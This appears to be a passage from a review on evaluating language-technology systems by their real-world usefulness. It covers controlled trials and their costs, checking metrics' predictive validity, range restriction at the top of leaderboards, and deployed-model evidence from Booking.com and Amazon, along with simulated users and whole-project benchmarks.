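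A before-and-after study needs no control group, but without one, anything else that changed in the meantime can distort its result. An observational study has no comparison, but it can still be informative when nobody did the job before. For example, the credit officers' employer could judge whether the alerts were worth reading, given that one in four was useful.

The smoking trial shows why a comparison group matters. Reiter's own team had built the tailored letters, and without a group that received the standard letter, the team might have credited any success to the tailoring. The standard-letter group had the highest success rate of the three, although the difference was not statistically significant.

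Evaluations of a system's effect in real use are rare in NLP. Reiter searched the titles and abstracts of the 105,850 papers then in the ACL Anthology, the field's main online archive, for terms such as "deployed" and "A/B test". Of 537 matches, 41 gave figures on such effects, and Reiter knew of four more papers from reading one conference's industry papers, for a total of 45, or 0.04% of the archive. The search had found only six of the ten relevant papers at that conference, so Reiter estimates that the true share is about 0.1%, and probably between 0.05% and 0.2%.

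The estimate is rough, but even 0.2% would be very low. Only 14 of the 45 papers described the evaluation in at least half a page with a table or figure. One paper described its metric scores in detail, then reported in a few sentences that the system had reduced delivery errors by 9%. The survey covers only one archive, though, and medical journals also publish trials of language software. Many papers in the archive are theoretical, and Reiter doesn't expect those to measure real-world effects.

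### Cost and changing models

Cost is the most common reason for not running a trial. Developers in METR's first trial were paid $150 an hour for about 490 hours, or roughly $74,000 before any analysis. At the same rate, a crossover with 50 documentary linguists working two hours each would cost $15,000, but recruiting that many might be harder than paying them. Reiter adds that researchers often need a partner who can deploy the system.

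Some tools can be tested without a large trial. A team can first use interviews to rule out tools with an obvious defect, and a crossover trial needs only about a dozen participants to detect a 30% cut in time. Software that already logs each correction could also hide its suggestions for randomly chosen sentences, which would turn ordinary use into a randomised trial with little extra work. Someone who assesses AI systems for part of Britain's National Health Service told Reiter that the lack of proper trials is a major barrier to using them.

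The models in a trial may be out of date before it ends, which is a harder objection to answer. METR's first trial ended in June 2025, and by the following February it believed the result no longer described current tools. One participant predicted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

This is a good reason not to quote an old percentage as if it were current. Findings about people and their work last longer, because a new model does not by itself give a company more reviewers or make users better at judging how much time they have saved.

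Researchers can also keep measuring as the models change, though the results so far are mixed. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who had adopted the coding agent Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Its effect on their output declined and then levelled off under two versions of the underlying model, and rose sharply when a third, Opus 4.5, came out. In a study of one company's developers, He and colleagues found no significant extra gain for AI users over non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. But few of the developers were still working without AI by then, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

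The shortage of non-users also changes what a trial should compare. For a developer who uses AI every day, working without it is no longer the best alternative, so a comparison with METR's "no AI" condition no longer measures how much a tool improves on that developer's best alternative. A trial that randomised tasks between the developer's current AI tool and a new one would be closer to the choice the developer faces, and fewer people would refuse to take part. However, the difference between two AI tools is likely to be smaller, so the trial would need more participants.

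## Testing whether a metric predicts usefulness

A controlled trial can show how much one tool helps, but nobody can run one for every system on a leaderboard. A more practical plan is to try a few systems with users, find a metric that agrees with the results, and judge later systems by that metric alone. This plan depends on the metric's *predictive validity*, which is how well its scores predict a later outcome that people care about. Developers seldom check this. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% reported any statistical testing of the benchmark's properties. Comparing scores with users' results is more demanding than most such tests, so it is probably even rarer.

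### How to check a metric against users

The check has four steps:

1. Choose systems that cover a range of scores, including several near the top, and score them all on the same data.
2. Give the same systems to intended end users in a timed study, and calculate the average benefit of each one over the users' usual method.
3. Correlate the scores with the benefits, using one pair of numbers per system.
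4. Write down a forecast for a system that played no part in the first three steps, then try that system with users.

Suppose a research group does this with six glossing tools:

| Tool | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Time saved | −10% | 2% | 5% | 18% | 14% | 22% |

The correlation is 0.97, and the line that fits the six tools best is

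time saved = 8.5 + 0.74 × (accuracy − 72.5)

For a seventh tool with an accuracy of 88%, the line predicts a saving of 20%, with a 95% prediction interval of 9% to 31%. The group can be fairly confident that the new tool will beat the linguists' usual method, but not about whether it will do better or worse than tool F.

The fourth step guards against chance correlations. If the group tries 20 metrics that have nothing to do with usefulness, on average one of them will correlate significantly with the users' results. The new system should also differ from the others in some way that matters. If all six tools produce a segmentation line, accuracy may predict the time saved very well, but it would then fail on a tool like GlossLM, which scored well but left the segmentation out.

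The number of systems limits such a study more than the number of users does. With 15 systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.51 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Recruiting more users makes each system's average more precise but doesn't lower that threshold.

Comparing one benchmark with another takes much less work. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for test items on a chosen subject. They found that models ranked at the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank near the bottom when they had to complete a passage on the same subject. At least one of those rankings must be a poor guide to choosing a model for that subject. Agreement between the rankings would show much less, because two metrics can share the same fault.

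### Agreement on single outputs

Many studies compare a metric with human results on single outputs, since one system can supply hundreds of sentences. The doctors' correction times for individual consultation notes are an example. A high correlation of this kind may only reflect the difference between easy and hard texts, which affects all systems alike:

| | Easy sentence | Hard sentence | Average |
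|---|---|---|---|
| System A | score 0.90, saves 20 s | score 0.50, saves 5 s | score 0.70, saves 12.5 s |
| System B | score 0.95, saves 17 s | score 0.55, saves 2 s | score 0.75, saves 9.5 s |

Across the four outputs, the correlation between score and time saved is 0.95. But on both sentences, system B scores higher and saves less time, perhaps because its output takes longer to check. Someone who chose between the systems by score would pick the less useful one.

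Conversely, differences between people and texts can hide a real difference between systems, which shows up only in the averages. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave translators language models trained with different amounts of computing. The amount of computing accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the grades of individual translations, but translators using models trained with more computing clearly got better grades on average.

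Which correlation matters depends on the decision. An agency choosing a translation system needs a metric whose scores track usefulness across systems, while software used to decide which sentences can skip human editing needs one whose scores track usefulness across single outputs.

### Why a good metric can fail at the top of a leaderboard

A correlation depends on how much the systems in the study differ. Suppose usefulness rises linearly with the score, with some noise from everything the score leaves out, such as layout or speed. If both quantities are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across all systems and their correlation is *r*, the score accounts for *r*² of the variance in usefulness and the noise for 1 − *r*².

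Now keep only the best systems, whose scores are closer together. Let *u* be the ratio of the narrower spread of scores to the wider one. The score's share of the variance shrinks to *r*²*u*², but the noise is as large as before. The correlation among the remaining systems is therefore

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

This effect is called *range restriction*. With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.3, *r*′ is 0.24 / √0.4176, or about 0.37.

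| Correlation across all systems | *u* = 0.5 | *u* = 0.3 | *u* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

If scores and usefulness both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.8 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen systems is the more useful one about 80% of the time. At a correlation of 0.37, this falls to 62%. The same metric can therefore separate weak systems from strong ones but be little help in ranking the top few.

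An extra point on the metric is still worth as much as before, on average, but the top systems differ by only a few points, so their other differences matter more. A larger test set would reduce the sampling noise in rankings but would not fix this problem. The formula may also overestimate the correlation among the top systems, because it assumes that the straight line continues to the top. If users gain nothing from accuracy above 90%, the correlation among systems above that level will be zero.

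### A shared task in which no metric predicted users' results

Belz and Gatt (2008), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, carried out most of this procedure on a shared task held in 2007. Systems had to describe one object so that a reader could tell it apart from others, such as one piece of furniture among several. Each system chose a set of the object's attributes, which the researchers converted into words.

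The researchers then tested 15 systems with 30 people in 2,250 trials, or 150 per system. Participants read a description, called up the pictures and clicked on the object they thought it described. The researchers recorded reading time, identification time and errors. Lower is better for all three, so a metric that predicts good results should correlate strongly and negatively with them.

| Metric (higher is meant to be better) | Reading time | Identification time | Errors |
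|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| NIST (BLEU with more weight on rare word sequences) | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.05 | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| Dice (shared attributes) | 0.12 | −0.28 | −0.39 |
| Minimality (share of descriptions with no unnecessary attribute) | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Only two of these correlations are statistically significant, and in both, a better score went with slower use. People took longer to read descriptions from systems with better NIST scores. They also took longer to act on descriptions from systems that produced more minimal ones, perhaps because an unnecessary detail such as colour makes an object easier to spot.

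BLEU, NIST and Dice all measure how closely a description resembles one written by a person. Their scores agreed closely, with BLEU correlating at 0.94 with NIST and 0.89 with Dice. A researcher who checked the metrics only against each other would have been reassured.

The individual systems show why BLEU failed. The system with the highest BLEU score, 0.521, had the slowest identification time, and the one with the lowest, 0.166, had the second slowest. Among the other 13 systems, the correlation between BLEU score and identification time is 0.18, which is still no sign that a higher score helps.

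Fifteen systems are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between BLEU and identification time runs from about −0.48 to 0.54. The systems' average identification times also differed by less than half a second, and people's error rates did not differ significantly between systems. Still, no measure of resemblance to human writing reliably predicted how well people would pick out the object, which is the whole purpose of such a description.

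### Deployed models at Booking.com and Amazon

Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, report a similar result from Booking.com, a travel site with many more users. The company uses machine learning to rank hotels, summarise reviews and guess what kind of trip a visitor is planning. It tests new models in randomised trials and measures business outcomes such as the share of visitors who book.

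The researchers compared 23 classifiers and ranking models with the versions they were meant to replace. For each pair, they calculated the improvement on stored data and the change in a business outcome during a trial. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between the two. With 23 comparisons, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so a strong positive correlation is unlikely among updates of this kind.

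Bernardi and colleagues suggest four reasons:

- The product may already have delivered most of the value it can.
- The old and new models may agree in most cases, which leaves few visitors whom the change could affect.
- The score may reward the wrong behaviour. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on screen. Visitors clicked on them to compare, then had too many similar options and booked less.
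- Visitors may find very accurate predictions unsettling.

Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, illustrates the second reason with a model that is right 80% of the time. A replacement that corrects half of its errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases would differ from it in only 15% of cases. Booking.com also lost about 0.5% of conversions when it deliberately slowed its pages by about 30%, so a better-scoring model that responds more slowly could reduce bookings.

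The 23 comparisons also cover different products. A 1% gain in one model's score may not be worth the same as a 1% gain in another's, so combining the products could hide a relationship that exists within each one.

The strongest evidence in the other direction also comes from a shop. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied 114 pairs of ranking models for Amazon's product search. To find the better model in each pair, they merged the two models' results into one list and looked at which products customers bought. They then scored all the models on about two million past queries.

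Their best metric adds up the purchased products in each list, with less credit for those further down. A product in position *j* counts for

1 / log₂(1 + *j*)

so first place is worth 1 and third place 0.5. (The metric then divides the total by the highest possible total for that query.) It picked the winner in 94% of all pairs, and in 97% of the 101 pairs where customers' purchases differed significantly. But when the researchers used the estimated probability of a purchase instead of the actual purchases, the same type of metric picked the winner in only about 73% to 75% of all pairs.

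The good version works so well partly because it counts nearly the same thing as the outcome. A shared task in glossing could do the same if its organisers had records of which suggestions linguists kept, changed or deleted, but a gold standard written without a system doesn't contain them.

### Experiments in which better models helped more

In Merali's translation experiment, 300 professionals translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each did one text alone as a baseline, then five more with one of 13 randomly assigned language models or without AI. Three experienced translators graded the results.

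For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Translators who had taken longer than the median on the baseline text saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, while the others saved 4.9%.

This is good evidence that better models can help professionals more, but it doesn't validate a benchmark. The predictor was the amount of computing used to train each model rather than a benchmark score, though the two usually rise together. The models covered just over a hundredfold range of computing, far wider than the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The analysis used nearly 1,400 tasks but compared only 13 models.

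*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared models' benchmark scores with the work of programmers who used them. The 243 participants, most of them students, had 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without a model, and others used one of seven models through either a chat window or automatic suggestions in the editor. As in real use, the models did not see a task's description unless the programmer typed it in.

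Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers generally worked faster with models that scored higher on coding benchmarks, whether they used chat or automatic suggestions. But the gains were not proportional to the differences in score. The researchers had chosen models with clear gaps between them, so their result supports using the benchmarks to separate weak models from strong ones.

They also tested a popular substitute for timing people, counting how often programmers accept a suggestion or copy code from the chat. These counts matched how helpful programmers thought the model was, but not how well the programmers performed. A company that ranks its models by acceptance rate may therefore be measuring appeal instead of usefulness.

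Merali's later experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), gave more mixed results. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, again with one of 13 models or none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. A tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%, but this estimate was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.31) and is consistent with anything from about 16% less time to 6% more.

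The results for quality are more surprising. Experts graded work by people alone, by people with AI and by the models alone, on tasks that needed no outside software:

| Who did the work | Average grade (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| People with any of the models | About 4.35, whatever the model |

The models' grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in computing, but the grades of the people who used them did not rise. People improved the weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard instead of getting the most out of the tool. Yet they had a reason to make full use of it, since a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, and with the strongest models they could often have reached that grade by handing in the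 answer unchanged.

Expert grading is about as good as intrinsic evaluation gets, but here the experts' grades for the models did not predict the quality of assisted work. In the translation experiment, assisted work did improve with larger models. A metric may therefore predict usefulness for translators but not for consultants.

How people use a model also affects how well its score predicts its usefulness. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. On its own, GPT-4o got 71% right and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 39%, a gap of 32 percentage points. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama raised it by 16, and the uncertainty ranges for the two gains overlapped.

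People even improved on questions the model could not solve alone. In a different experiment, 1,621 people received fixed advice and could not ask follow-up questions. The same analysis found that they improved only when the AI was right, and did worse than people working alone when it was wrong. The model's accuracy therefore matters more directly when users can only accept or reject an answer. But the main experiment included only two models, so we cannot tell from it how well accuracy would predict how much a third would help users.

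### Can range restriction explain the contrast?

The positive experiments all compared very different models, where the formula predicts the clearest results. Booking.com compared proven models with their intended replacements, so the range of scores was probably narrow. If their spread was 30% of the spread across good and bad models, the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.26, would correspond to a correlation of about 0.67 over the full range. Nobody knows the real ratio, but the data don't show that the scores are useless for telling good models from bad ones.

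Range restriction is a poor explanation for the metrics' failure to predict usefulness in the shared task on describing objects. The systems' BLEU scores ranged from 0.166 to 0.521, and people's reading and identification times differed significantly between systems. The metrics failed because they rewarded resemblance to human writing instead of ease of use. Range restriction also can't explain why the consultants' grades stayed flat, because the models' own grades ranged from below 4 to about 6. Those grades stayed flat because the consultants didn't carry the quality of the model's answer over into their own.

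The Amazon result suggests that a narrow range does not always prevent a metric from predicting usefulness. The models a company considers worth testing on customers are probably fairly similar, yet the best metric nearly always identified the winner. The last row of the table of correlations shows that a metric can still rank similar systems if it leaves out very little.

In the translation experiment, each tenfold increase in computing saved translators 12.3% of their time. If that rate also holds at the top of a leaderboard, a model trained with twice as much computing as its rival would save a translator about 4% more time. This is a real benefit for a large agency, but confirming it would take a trial with hundreds of translators, and a difference in layout or response time, which most metrics leave out, could easily outweigh it.

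### Simulated users

Since trials with people are expensive, some researchers use a language model to play the user. They give the model a goal and some background, let it talk to the system under test, and score the outcome. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built ImpactBench this way, which let them run far more conversations than most research groups could afford with people.

A simulated user is a kind of metric, so it needs the same check. Researchers have to test the same systems with real and simulated users and see whether the results agree. In the medical chatbot experiment by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did not predict the failures that occurred with real ones. A language model given the whole scenario is less likely to leave out symptoms than a real user is.

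Training on real conversations can make simulations more realistic. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected the conversations that Riedl and Weidmann later analysed. They trained a simulated user on some of them and tested it on questions it had not seen. Its correlation with real users' accuracy rose by more than 0.20. But this method requires a user study first, and the test covered new questions but not new systems. A team ranking next year's models would still have to show that the simulated user responds to them as people do.

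ImpactBench had experts review its conversations. In 83.3% of the reviewed cases, most of the experts agreed with the automatic judge. ImpactBench also asked experts on its own team how realistic the simulated users seemed. These checks support the scoring of the conversations, but a simulated conversation can seem realistic and still end differently from a real one.

Simulated users are therefore most useful for finding faults before a trial, such as a chatbot never asking about missing symptoms. They are poorly suited to measuring time saved, because a language model doesn't take 15 seconds to read a sentence or get tired after the hundredth one. Researchers would have to supply a figure for checking time themselves.

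### Whole-project benchmarks

Another way to get closer to real work is to test systems on complete jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

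This avoids several of the problems with shared tasks. The projects come from paying clients, the agent has to deliver the finished product, and the standard is what a professional delivered. The leading systems' scores are also still far apart, so range restriction matters less than on a benchmark where they all score above 90%.

But the index scores delivered work, not the help a system gives a specialist. It suits a client who would otherwise hire a freelancer, though it leaves out the work of checking what the agent delivers. If the client gave the best agent ten projects, about four would come back good enough, and the client would have to work out which four. A client who can't judge the work might need to pay a professional to do that.

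The score could understate or overstate how useful the agent is to a freelancer who uses it as an assistant. A project that fails the test may still contain a draft that saves hours of work, and one that passes may be hard to revise when the client asks for a change. The consultants' results show that the gap between a model's performance alone and its usefulness as an assistant can be large, because the strongest models did better work alone than people did with the models' help.

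Researchers could also use the same projects to measure assistance, by randomly assigning freelancers to work with one of several agents or with their usual tools and recording the time taken and the quality of the result. If the agents that score highest when working alone also help freelancers most, and the pattern holds for an agent released later, the index would be an inexpensive way to predict usefulness to specialists as well as to clients.
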